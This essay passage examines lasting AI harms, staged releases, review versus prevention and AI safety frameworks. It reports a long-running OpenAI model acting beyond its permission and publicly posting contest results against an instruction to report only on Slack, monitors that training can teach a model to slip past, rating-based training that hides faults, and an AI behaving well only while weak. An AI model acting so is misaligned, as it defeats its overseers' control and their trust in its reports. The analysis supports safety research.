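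Agents did much better when the service itself was prepared for failures. In another test, the service carried out a request but its confirmation got lost, so an agent that tried again might charge a customer twice. With the ordinary labels, which only some of the services could read, agents recovered in about 33 per cent of runs. When every service recognised repeated requests, they recovered in 97 per cent. Sah and colleagues used 12 tasks and imitations of real services, so the exact numbers may not carry over, but the difference is large and came from changing the services while keeping the same models.

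*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes another way of preparing. The system logs the agent's actions and pairs actions with predefined ones that undo them. If the task fails, it works backwards through the log, because later actions may depend on earlier ones. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, criticizes a similar design for assuming that the undoing actions exist and that somebody can reconstruct the earlier state. These assumptions fail when effects are irreversible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an undoing action can also fail. For example, a company might cancel an order, but the refund might not go through.

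### What people receive after AI harm

Outside the laboratory, repair depends more on whether anyone attempts it than on software. *What Comes After Harm?*, by Xiao, Zou and colleagues, examined the responses to 1,060 incidents that volunteers had entered before December 2024 in AIAAIC, a public collection of AI failures and controversies. The last column of the table, which compares each response with the kinds of action described so far, is a judgement added here and not part of their study.

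| Response | Incidents | Share | What it does for existing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% | Little by itself, though an apology or a correction may help |
| Removal of content, or recall of a product | 121 | 11% | Removing content repairs, but a recall mostly prevents new harm |
| Fines, criminal charges or dismissals | 114 | 11% | Punishes, usually without paying the victims |
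| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% | Prevents new harm |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% | Repairs, as far as money can |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% | Prevents new harm |

Xiao and colleagues found some form of remedy in 25 per cent of the incidents, but they count fines and other punishments as remedies. Content removals, recalls and payments add up to 186 incidents, so at most 17.5 per cent led to correction or compensation, and fewer if some led to both. Public statements were about eight times as common as payments.

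Some of the payments were large. One company that sold inaccurate background checks provided $10.5 million in relief to the people affected. Money can replace lost wages, but it doesn't by itself correct the record or bring back a job that went to someone else. According to Xiao and her co-authors, the companies and courts that arranged such payments also gave victims little say in them.

The true share of people who receive something could be higher or lower. The collection relies mainly on news reports, which miss private refunds and quiet corrections, and some entries are controversies in which no identifiable person lost anything. A language model sorted the responses and agreed with human coders on 87 per cent of them in a check of 200 incidents, so a figure as small as 6 per cent could be far from the true value.

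The collection also leaves out harm that never became public. Hopkins and her co-authors argue that somebody has to recognise a harm before anyone can put it right, and in all 1,060 incidents somebody already had. An applicant who doesn't know that a biased screen rejected them is not in the data and has no reason to ask for a remedy. Such people depend entirely on the developer or the employer to search the records and contact them.

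## Choosing between faster withdrawal, a smaller release and prevention

Victims of AI failures seldom have the harm repaired, so a developer does better to avoid causing lasting effects. It can withdraw a faulty model faster, release each new model to a small share of users first, or prevent the harm by making certain actions impossible or checking them before they take effect.

In the formula, faster withdrawal shortens the exposure time, T. A smaller release lowers the flow harm per hour, f, and the number of lasting effects per hour, s, because fewer people use the faulty model at a time. Prevention lowers s and can also remove the fixed loss, K.

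| Kind of harm | What helps most | Why | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow harm | Faster detection and withdrawal | The harm ends with the last use | The developer can't end the use of downloaded weights |
| Effects that fade | Faster withdrawal, then repair | Each hour saved avoids new effects, and repair removes old ones | A late repair finds few effects left |
| Effects that stay | Smaller release, and checks before the model acts | The harm depends on how many effects the model ever creates | Some effects usually arise before anyone notices the fault |
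| Effects that spread | Prevention, and detection within hours | Copies multiply while nobody is looking | People outside the developer's control make the copies |
| Single large loss | Prevention | The loss may come before any warning | Somebody has to foresee that kind of loss |

The clinic's chatbot shows why the kind of harm matters more than the speed of the response. Even a faster shutdown might not have reduced the harm to the patient at all. But the clinic could have withheld the chatbot's permission to post on public web pages with almost no loss of usefulness, since a clinic's chatbot has no reason to post there.

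### A first release to 1 per cent of users

Suppose a fault causes 50 incidents an hour when everybody uses a new model. The developer recognises the fault after 100 incidents and then needs 24 hours to withdraw the model.

| | Release to all users | Release to 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per hour | 50 | 0.5 |
| Time until detection | 2 hours | 200 hours |
| Incidents before detection | 100 | 100 |
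| Incidents during withdrawal | 1,200 | 12 |
| Total | 1,300 | 112 |

The small release avoids 1,188 incidents, all of them after detection. To do as well with a full release, the developer would have to withdraw the model in about 14 minutes. The 100 incidents that the developer needed to notice the fault still happen with the small release, spread over eight days.

Better detection would reduce those 100 incidents. If the developer recognised the fault after ten, the total would fall from 1,300 to 1,210 for the full release and from 112 to 22 for the small one. Better detection therefore prevents a much larger share of the incidents when the developer starts with a small release.

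Each person in the small group uses the faulty model for 224 hours instead of 26, and so runs nearly nine times the risk of a user in a full release. That is hard to justify if the harm is serious and nobody has asked them whether they accept it.

The example assumes that detection takes a fixed number of incidents, which is reasonable if somebody has to notice a pattern in complaints. If the developer instead finds faults in a review every 48 hours, a fault that begins just after one review causes 3,600 incidents in a full release and 36 in the small one, so the small release causes 99 per cent fewer incidents.

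A small release can miss rare faults. Suppose people have ten million conversations a day with a model, and one in a million goes badly wrong. A full release would produce about ten incidents a day, but a 1 per cent release would produce about one every ten days. A developer that runs the small release for a week has about an even chance of seeing no incidents, and may then release the faulty model to everybody.

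The same division applies to a single large loss. If its hourly rate λ is 0.001 in a full release, the chance that it happens before withdrawal ends is 2.6 per cent. In the small release the chance is 0.22 per cent, and nearly all of that (0.2 per cent) comes from the 200 hours before detection.

Spreading effects can even reverse the small release's advantage. Suppose people copy the effects, so that their number grows by 2 per cent an hour, and the developer can't start removing copies until it has withdrawn the model. The full release then leaves about 1,700 effects to remove after 26 hours, and the small release leaves about 2,200 after 224 hours, because the early ones had more than a week to multiply. The copies might also bring complaints sooner, which would help the small release. Still, a developer that fears spreading effects should watch a small release closely.

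### The limits of review and reversal

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, try to work out mathematically how far monitoring and undoing can make up for a lack of prevention when the harm can't be undone. Their August paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, is preliminary, the views are their own, and all the numbers are illustrative.

They start from the way banks estimate losses on loans, which is to multiply the probability of default by the share of the loan lost and the amount owed. For an AI agent this becomes

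expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach.

The probability of a harmful action rises with the number of steps the agent takes before a person checks it. Severity is the size of the harm minus the part that people can recover. How much they can recover depends on whether they detect the action in time and can reverse it. Reach, or "blast radius", is how many records, accounts or systems the action can affect.

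Multiplying the averages of these factors gives an answer that is too low, because an attack on the agent raises them all at once. The table uses the rates from their simulation, in which attackers target 3 per cent of sessions and a session has 12 steps. The $100 of harm per record and the 400 records are invented.

| | Ordinary session | Session under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful action per step | 0.4% | 18% |
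| Chance per session | 4.7% | 91% |
| Share of the harm people can recover | 85% | 25% |
| Severity per record | $15 | $75 |
| Records within reach | 400 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm per session | About $280 | About $68,000 |

The true average over all sessions is about $2,300. Averaging each factor over all sessions and then multiplying the averages gives about $510.

A bank holds capital, money set aside to cover unexpected losses. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing similar exists for irreversible harm, since no reserve can undo a data leak. They therefore compare three kinds of control a firm can use: reviewing the agent's actions, making them easier to reverse, and preventing dangerous ones by removing the agent's ability to take them.

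In their proof, irreversible actions occur in about 0.6 per cent of sessions, and each does at least $50,000 of damage. The firm limits the average loss in its worst 1 per cent of sessions to $2,500. Because irreversible actions occur in fewer than 1 per cent of sessions, they all fit within that worst group, and the average loss there must be at least $50,000 × 0.6 ÷ 1, or about $30,000. This calculation doesn't depend on review or reversal, so no amount of spending on them can bring the average down to $2,500. The simulated average was worse, at about $148,000, because most losses were well above $50,000. To meet the limit, the firm had to make about 99 per cent of irreversible actions impossible.

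A developer can do this calculation before release, using rough guesses for the damage and the probability. If the result is many times the acceptable loss, better monitoring won't be enough.

Nagaraj and Lee also show that using many agents doesn't average out a fault they share. In their simulation, a single agent needed protection equivalent to $2,245 against recoverable losses. The figure fell to $153 per agent with 256 independent agents, but only to $782 with 256 agents built on the same model. This is a reason for a small first release, which keeps most users on an older version and so limits how many agents share a fault that the older version doesn't have.

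### Can a reviewer stop the irreversible action?

The proof assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the assumption is a claim about how a particular system works, and that a firm must defend it for each system.

Their simulation, which comes before the proof, doesn't make this assumption. In it, a reviewer blocks nine in ten of the harmful actions that reach them. More review reduces irreversible losses, but better reversal does not. About 6.6 harmful actions still get past review in every 10,000 sessions, so a service with a million sessions a year would have about 660.

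If review stops some share of the irreversible actions, the unavoidable loss shrinks by that share. On the figures above, review would have to stop more than 98 per cent of them to bring the average down from $148,000 to $2,500. If the firm could accept $25,000, stopping about 83 per cent would be enough. Whether the proof's "never" still holds therefore depends on how good the reviewers are and how much loss people will accept. For very severe harm the answer may still be "never" in practice, because few reviewers catch 98 per cent of what they are looking for.

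A later chapter makes the argument using the probability of an irreversible event by time T, which is 1 − e^(−λT), the expression used earlier for a single large loss. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that this probability is the same however many monitors a firm uses and however quickly they react. They assume that the irreversible step takes no time and that nothing the firm does while the agent is running changes the event's rate, λ.

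This assumption ignores the possibility that someone notices a different problem first and stops the agent. Nagaraj and Lee reply, correctly, that a monitor detects the irreversible step only when it happens. But an earlier sign may be enough reason to stop the agent, such as the refusals the Medicare agent met before its breach. The assumption fits an agent that gives no warning better than one that gives several.

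A firm can also make the step take time by delaying the action before it becomes final. A bank can settle a payment the next day, and the wholesaler in the earlier example could hold its agent's emails in an outbox. Nagaraj and Lee accept that this breaks their assumption. The longer the delay compared with the time needed to notice and react, the more the irreversible action behaves like a reversible one. But they count the delay as prevention because the firm has to build it into the system beforehand.

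Delaying an action achieves nothing unless somebody uses the delay to check it. Suppose a checker takes two hours on average to spot a bad email, with the same chance of spotting it at any moment. A one-hour hold lets the checker catch 39 per cent of bad emails before they are sent, and a six-hour hold lets them catch 95 per cent. With no checker, a hold of any length only sends the email later. Holding an action back and monitoring it therefore depend on each other, so it would be a mistake to choose only one.

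*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) puts such actions in a separate class, "pausable", alongside reversible, compensable and irreversible actions. The less people can repair an action's effects afterwards, the more evidence and independent review the paper recommends beforehand.

The firm can remove a system's ability to take some actions. Nagaraj and Lee give the examples of a trading system that refuses any order above a fixed size, a coding agent without the password to the live database, and a customer service agent that can't issue payments. Each restriction makes the agent less useful. A firm that wants its agent to issue refunds can't block payments entirely, and a hold with a cap on the amount may be the best it can do.

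### "Instantaneous or irremediable"

OpenAI has applied a similar distinction to whole areas of capability. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, it tracks a capability most closely only if the risk meets five criteria.

1. Plausible: somebody can trace a path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can show how close a model is to making the harm possible.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
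4. Net new: nobody could do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once or can't remedy it.

Harm meets the fifth criterion if it is either instantaneous or irremediable. An attack that stopped a country's payment systems for a day would be instantaneous, even though engineers could restore the systems. An engineered virus might do little harm in its first week, but it could already be impossible to contain, which would make the harm irremediable.

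If a harm is instantaneous but people can remedy it, backups and rehearsed recovery are worthwhile. If it is slow but irremediable, recovery plans don't help much, and the developer has to prevent the events that lead to it.

Neither condition settles whether withdrawing the model would help, because OpenAI's wording concerns what happens after the harmful outcome. A novice might need months to go from first asking a model for help with a pathogen to releasing the pathogen. Blocking that person in the second month could prevent the disaster, unless the model had already told them everything they needed. To judge a withdrawal, the developer would have to add the time between first request and release to the test.

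OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach its "High" level, and also during development for models that reach "Critical".

The criterion also affects which risks the framework leaves out. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the framework, to be handled through the company's rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz could find no technical reason for this except the fifth criterion, which he traces to Meta. He partly defends the criterion, agreeing that a harm people can deal with after it starts is a good candidate to leave out. But he objects that people might be unable to undo the effects of persuasion, because they could be persuaded not to try.

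In the experiments described earlier, most of the AI's effect on political attitudes faded without any remedy, which is a reason to leave persuasion out. But those experiments tested single conversations, and Mowshowitz worries about persuasion that continues.

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet laws in California and the European Union, covers harmful manipulation. It defines the risks it covers partly by size (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident) and doesn't require the harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. For many manipulation risks, OpenAI prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. That makes sense if the effects fade, but much less if people act on them quickly.

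The newer document doesn't replace the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer document in May, it called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, still uses the framework to classify a new model, Astra, as the company's first at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August may still change the fifth criterion.

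### A threshold based on spread

*Beyond Remediation* proposes a different threshold, the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline. A harm crosses it only if it is irreversible, damages trust or credibility across many decisions, and spreads through networks faster than a central authority can contain it.

The proposal leaves repairable harms to ordinary remedies and sets out three responses to the rest. It suggests strict liability for irreversible harms that stay local, meaning the company pays even if no one proves it was careless. For irreversible harms that spread through society, it recommends design precautions such as traceable human oversight, labels showing where content came from, and interfaces that slow people down. It assigns job losses from automation that works as intended to economic policy.

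The table applies the baseline and OpenAI's fifth criterion to four invented cases. The classifications are judgements, and the proposal's supporters might dispute some of them.

| Harm | OpenAI's fifth criterion | Systemic Irreversibility Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot publishes one patient's record | Irremediable, but too small to count as severe | Irreversible but local, so strict liability |
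| An AI-assisted attack on a chemical plant kills thousands | Instantaneous and irremediable | Irreversible but local, so strict liability |
| An attack stops payments for a day | Instantaneous | Restorable, so ordinary remedies |
| False stories outrun corrections for years | Doubtful, and OpenAI handles persuasion elsewhere | Systemic, so precautions in the design |

The baseline is better at catching misinformation, which it was partly designed to do. It does badly with the chemical plant because its conditions about trust and networks don't fit physical injury, and strict liability only compensates the survivors.

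Under both thresholds, the patient would only be compensated after the harm. That is defensible for a rule that decides where governments or companies must take heavy precautions. But a developer shouldn't conclude that only enormous harms are worth preventing, since one permission setting would have protected the patient.

### What caution costs

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a general argument for caution about irreversible steps. They considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. If people will later learn more about what the area is worth, they should be more reluctant to develop it now than the expected benefit alone suggests, because developing it gives up the chance to use what they learn. This is true even if they don't mind risk.

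Publishing a model's weights is a comparable step. Suppose publication would bring a benefit of 10 this year. Next year the developer will learn whether the published weights will from then on bring a further benefit of 60 or a harm of 50, and the two are equally likely. On average, publishing now is worth 10 + 30 − 25, or 15, while waiting a year and publishing only in the good case is worth 30. A developer that compared publishing now only with never publishing would go ahead, although waiting is worth twice as much. If the developer could take the weights back in the bad case, publishing now would be worth 40 and there would be no reason to wait.

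The argument holds only if the developer can learn which case is true while waiting. If publishing is the only way to find out, waiting has no benefit.

Precautions can be irreversible too, as Charles Kolstad argued about climate policy in *Learning and Stock Effects in Environmental Regulation* (1996). Carbon dioxide stays in the air, which favours cutting emissions early. But money spent on equipment to cut emissions can't be recovered if warming turns out to be less harmful than people feared, which favours waiting. Knowing that a harm is irreversible therefore isn't enough to decide how much to spend on preventing it now.

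Suppose a developer can build a review centre for 40, which it can't recover, and there is an even chance that next year's evidence will show the centre was unnecessary. If it waits, it pays 20 on average for the centre, but harm may happen in the meantime. If that harm is 15 on average, waiting is better, and if it is 30, building now is better. The harm during the wait would outweigh the expected saving if it could kill thousands of people, but not if it only spoiled dinners.

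Kolstad's results suggested that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one because it keeps more flexibility. AI developers can apply the same idea by preferring precautions that they can lift. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. That is expensive, but the company can end the expense whenever the monitoring proves unnecessary. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company also paused part of its training for two weeks, and it can't recover that time. A developer that releases a model to 1 per cent of users can open it to everybody on any day it chooses, but the other 99 per cent lose whatever use they would have had until then.

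## Whether persistent harm defeats the case for learning by deployment

A wide release shows a developer more faults than a small one, but it also exposes more people to a faulty model. The argument that fast withdrawal makes a wide release worthwhile depends on two claims. The first is that failures do little harm because the developer withdraws the model early. The second is that failures reveal faults that tests missed, which the developer can then keep out of later models. Stock harm weakens the first claim directly, since part of the harm comes after the withdrawal. It weakens the second only if the harm appears too late for the developer to use the lesson.

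Defenders of iterative deployment can therefore admit that some failures are expensive, because lessons last too. A failure pays for itself if

n · q · H₂ > H₁.

The lesson from a failure prevents more expected harm than the failure caused when n · q · H₂ > H₁. Here H₁ is the harm from the failure, n is the number of later releases in which the developer uses the lesson, q is the chance that each of them would otherwise have had the same fault, and H₂ is the harm the fault would then have done. In the invented failure used earlier to calculate the value of speed, withdrawal after 24 hours left 26,400 units of harm and withdrawal after 72 hours left 79,200. If the developer catches the first failure in one day and the lesson prevents a repeat that would have run for three, the condition is met once n · q exceeds one third. Two later releases, each with a one-in-five chance of repeating the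 fault, would be enough.

Lasting effects raise both sides of the inequality, because they increase both the harm done in discovering a fault and the harm prevented by not repeating it. Without lasting effects, the two totals would have been 2,400 and 7,200 units, and the threshold would still be one third.

The inequality does not account for who is harmed. The people harmed in the first failure are seldom the ones who benefit from the lesson, and usually nobody asked them whether they accepted the risk. The inequality also compares learning from the failure with learning nothing. If a test or a smaller release would have taught the developer the same thing, the wide release caused extra harm without teaching the developer anything more.

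### What OpenAI learned from pausing a model

OpenAI's July 2026 account is good evidence that failures can be instructive. The company gave a limited internal group access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model kept trying where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user, and it sometimes did things it had no permission to do. OpenAI's tests had missed this because they were designed for models that work for shorter periods.

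After pausing access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in real use. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to remember them. It also added a monitor that follows a whole run, whereas older controls had judged one action at a time. The monitor can stop the run and alert the user. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gives no numbers and notes that the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour.

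OpenAI probably would not have written those tests without the failures. But the failures did little harm mainly because only a few OpenAI employees had the model and the company monitored them from the start, and less because it withdrew the model quickly.

One effect lasted despite a quick correction. In an internal test, OpenAI gave the model the task from a public contest, which is to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to report its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions ask entrants to post results publicly, and the model followed those instead. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six successive record entries cite it, including one by a model from Anthropic that another company was testing. The method was an improvement, so the contestants benefited. But if the post had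 contained a customer's secret, other people would also have seen it before OpenAI closed the post.

On 20 July, OpenAI also reported no serious breach of its safeguards in the several weeks since it had restored access. The Medicare breach was a month old by then, but OpenAI apparently did not yet know about it. The next day it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The restored model may not have been involved in either incident, but together they show how much a company can miss in a few weeks.

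### Two economic models and what they treat as reversible

Economists have studied a larger version of the same question, which is how fast a society should adopt AI when nobody knows whether it is harmful. In the model in Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a regulator chooses what share of the economy adopts AI in the first of two periods, then chooses again in the second. If AI is harmful, its damage exceeds its benefit, so a regulator who knew this would stop it. The chance of learning whether AI is harmful in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

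Suppose that full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 10 per period, that harmful AI does damage of 30 per period, and that AI has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful. The two periods count equally here, although Gans gives the second a little less weight. In the first period, full adoption loses 2 on average (10 minus 40 per cent of 30). In the second, the regulator keeps AI only if it has proved harmless, which is worth 6 on average (60 per cent of 10). The total gain is 4, so a regulator who learns by adopting AI should adopt it everywhere, even though one who could learn nothing would never adopt it on these numbers.

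This relies on being able to stop adoption. If adoption is irreversible, whatever the regulator allows in the first period continues in the second, even after the damage is discovered. The table gives the best share to adopt in the first period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning possible | Learning from use, adoption reversible | Learning from use, adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
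| 30% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

(The shares are calculated directly from Gans's payoffs because the formulas for the best share in his January 2024 draft do not quite follow from them.) When adoption is irreversible, an optimistic regulator restricts it to limit how much AI could get stuck in use, while a mildly pessimistic one adopts some AI in order to learn. At 40 per cent, adopting AI to learn is no longer worthwhile.

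Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for delay. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. There may be a disaster, meaning that the technology turns out to have many harmful uses. If a disaster is coming at all, it arrives at a constant yearly rate λ, however many sectors have switched. Society therefore learns by waiting. If p is the initial chance that a disaster is coming, then after t years without one the chance has fallen to

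p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p).

In their example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming, p, is 20 per cent, and λ is 0.05, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. The chance that one is coming falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40.

When the disaster strikes, some sectors can't switch back. A sector should adopt the technology only when its gain this year exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance of getting stuck, times the discounted value of the damage and lost output that would follow. With half of the sectors getting stuck and damage worth one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years. It takes almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage. (If the damage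 is smaller than the output, faster improvement speeds adoption up.)

The slow pace of adoption depends heavily on the chance that a sector can't switch back. Applying the paper's condition with the lower growth rate implies that the first sector should switch after about 18 years. If every sector could switch back, the expected loss would be zero and all of them should switch as soon as the new technology was better, which is almost immediately in the example. Waiting also gives up little in the example, because the two technologies start out equally good and the new one is only about 13 per cent better after 20 years.

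Neither paper gives a reason to delay reversible adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman get their long delay by assuming that many sectors could never reverse adoption, while Gans's strongest case for speed assumes that all of them could. Gans also thinks that learning requires use. Acemoglu and Lensman assume, partly for simplicity, that it requires only time, but they acknowledge in their conclusion that early adoption may help people learn.

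The record of AI products mostly supports Gans on learning. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. They add that the developers of an early Bing chatbot evidently did not expect long conversations, in which it behaved erratically. But the essay also shows that learning from use can be slow. Developers of self-driving cars improved them by driving them in increasingly realistic conditions, which took over two decades because safety limited how much they could scale up each round.

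Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a middle course in which the regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a trial in a sandbox, a controlled setting. If there is a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the algorithm. This makes most sense where a trial can reveal the fault, as it probably would have with the antibiotics.

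For stock harm, the two models' similarities matter more than their differences. In both, damage occurs only while people are using the technology, and "irreversible" means that they can't stop using it (Acemoglu and Lensman's example is schools that can't give up ChatGPT). Gans's reversible case therefore assumes that all harm is flow harm.

Adding persistent damage to his model shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose adoption is fully reversible, but a share of the first period's damage continues through the second, after everybody has stopped using AI. In the 40 per cent example, this adds an average loss of 12 times that share (40 per cent of 30). The gain from adopting AI to learn about it was 4, so adoption produces a net loss if more than a third of the damage continues. A regulator who checked only whether society could stop using AI would recommend full adoption and expect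 a gain, when the average result could be a loss of up to 8.

Repair reduces that loss, but it also weakens the reason to deploy early. Gans finds that when adoption is reversible, better ways of limiting damage reduce the benefit of adopting AI in order to learn, because there is then less damage for learning to prevent.

### Problems that nobody sees

All of this assumes that harmful use can be detected. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, questions that in his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. By iterative design he means building something, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and trying again. He thinks that if this works for advanced AI, people will probably be all right, because companies fix the faults their customers complain about. He therefore argues that safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't work. The most basic is a problem that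 stays hidden until it has caused a disaster.

His main example is a standard training method in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards answers they rate well. This removes faults that the raters can see, but faults that they can't see, or that they like, survive and may get worse. The flattering version of GPT-4o was a mild example, since users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like it.

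Wentworth also imagines somebody asking a powerful future model to design a cheap fusion power generator. The design works, but it would also be easy to turn into a bomb, and nobody thought to ask about that. The customer doesn't complain, so the model appears to have no fault. This would be a stock harm, because once the plans are circulating, the developer gains little by withdrawing the model.

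Wentworth's argument is about where researchers should put their effort, so it does not establish how often problems stay hidden. Some readers of the essay objected that iteration rarely succeeds or fails completely, and that training on ratings may fix some problems while hiding others. Wentworth thought such mixed cases were too rare to matter, but neither side had a way to measure them. A later reply, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, considers whether people could take a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and carefully improve it until it fully accepts correction. It also describes trying to build a superintelligence of this kind as reckless and likely to fail.

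A developer can look for problems that users don't report, as OpenAI did by watching what its long-running model did. But it faces a milder version of Wentworth's problem. If it trains the model against the failures its monitor catches, the monitor will catch fewer of them, whether the model behaves better or its remaining failures are of a kind the monitor misses. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs evidence that it did not use in training, such as a different monitor or a search for lasting effects in the outside world.

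### One critical try

A hidden problem is worst if its first visible effect is a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everybody, argues in *AGI Ruin* that people must therefore get alignment, meaning an AI's agreement with its makers' intentions, right on the "first critical try". *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* quotes him as saying that a misaligned system intelligent enough to be dangerous kills everyone, "and then we don't get to try again". He writes that he would not call the problem impossible if people had a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

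Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepts the first but rejects the second, since he expects researchers to learn a lot by trial and error on weaker systems. He worries instead that nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they build a dangerous system, and that they may not be able to tell clearly from experiments which lessons will carry over. A comment under *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a later post on unrecoverable failure, collects this and similar replies.

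Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, adds that people sometimes get complicated things right on the first attempt, such as the moon landing. They usually manage it by practising in lower-stakes situations that are similar enough to the real one. AI developers, for instance, might catch a system trying to take over and learn from that. Carlsmith thinks much of the worry about critical tries is really a worry that this kind of practice will not work for AI.

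The reply rebuts the claim that earlier failures are uninformative, but it does not make the critical failure itself less harmful, and it applies only if the small failures resemble the large one. An AI that behaved well only while it was too weak to succeed at anything worse would produce none of the small failures that people hoped to learn from. Stein-Perlman's expectation that small-scale misuse will come before large-scale misuse depends on the same resemblance.

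In the inequality above, n is zero for a catastrophe that ends everything, because no later release can use the lesson. After most unrecoverable losses, later releases still can. If a chatbot publishes a patient's diagnosis, the patient can't make it private again, and the mistake is critical for them. But every other clinic can learn from it, so n may be in the thousands for medicine as a whole.

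### A lesson that took a generation

Harm can also show too late, which puts it between harm that shows at once and harm that nobody survives to study. In one well-documented medical case, American doctors from the 1940s prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women, believing it prevented miscarriages. Most of the women and their babies seemed well. In April 1971, Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer reported on eight young women in Boston, aged 15 to 22, with a vaginal cancer that was extremely rare at that age. Seven of the eight mothers had taken DES in early pregnancy, compared with none of 32 mothers of similar daughters without the cancer. That November, the Food and Drug Administration advised doctors not to give DES to pregnant women.

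It took about 25 years to detect the harm and another seven months to withdraw the drug. An instant response to the 1971 paper would have shortened the period of exposure by about 2 per cent. Better monitoring could have helped more, but even someone who had followed every exposed daughter from the mid-1940s would probably have found few cancers before about 1960, because the daughters had to grow up first. By the time the warning came, between five and ten million American mothers and children had been exposed.

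Stopping the prescriptions protected later children but did nothing for daughters already born. Discovering the harm still helped those daughters, because doctors could examine exposed women regularly and find cancers early. About one exposed daughter in a thousand developed this cancer, but more had other problems that took even longer to measure. In 2011, Robert Hoover and colleagues estimated that 33 per cent of exposed women had experienced infertility by age 45, compared with 16 per cent of unexposed women.

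The researchers were also lucky that DES caused a cancer doctors hardly ever saw in young women, so eight cases stood out. If it had instead slightly increased the rate of a common disease, eight cases would have gone unnoticed, and doctors might have kept prescribing it for years. Many possible lasting harms of AI would also be increases in common problems. People already lose jobs, hold mistaken opinions and write insecure code for reasons unrelated to AI, so a moderate increase is hard to notice and harder to trace to one version of a model.

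Frequent model replacement makes learning by deployment even harder. If a developer releases a new model every four months, and the first has a fault whose harm takes two years to appear, the sixth successor will be in use by the time the harm appears. If every successor inherited the fault, seven models will have created lasting effects before anyone learns of it. If an unrelated change removed the fault from the second model, the developer will have nothing left to withdraw and can use the lesson only to find and repair the first model's effects. Even that requires records of what the first model produced, which the developer may have deleted.

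In 1953, William Dieckmann and colleagues at the University of Chicago published a controlled trial of about 1,600 women, which found that DES did not prevent miscarriages. Doctors could have stopped prescribing it then, 18 years before anyone knew about the cancers, but many carried on. Testing for benefits can be quick even when harms are slow to appear, so a developer can avoid some unknown lasting harm by not giving a model abilities that nobody has shown to be useful.

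### Which forms of the argument survive

For flow harm, both claims largely hold. The harm ends with the last use, so the failure does little damage if the developer notices it soon, and the developer learns about the fault while it can still study the model. Gans's result for reversible adoption applies with little change, and it favours release even when the developer is somewhat pessimistic. The main exceptions are faults that users enjoy and don't report, and models with published weights, whose use the developer can't end.

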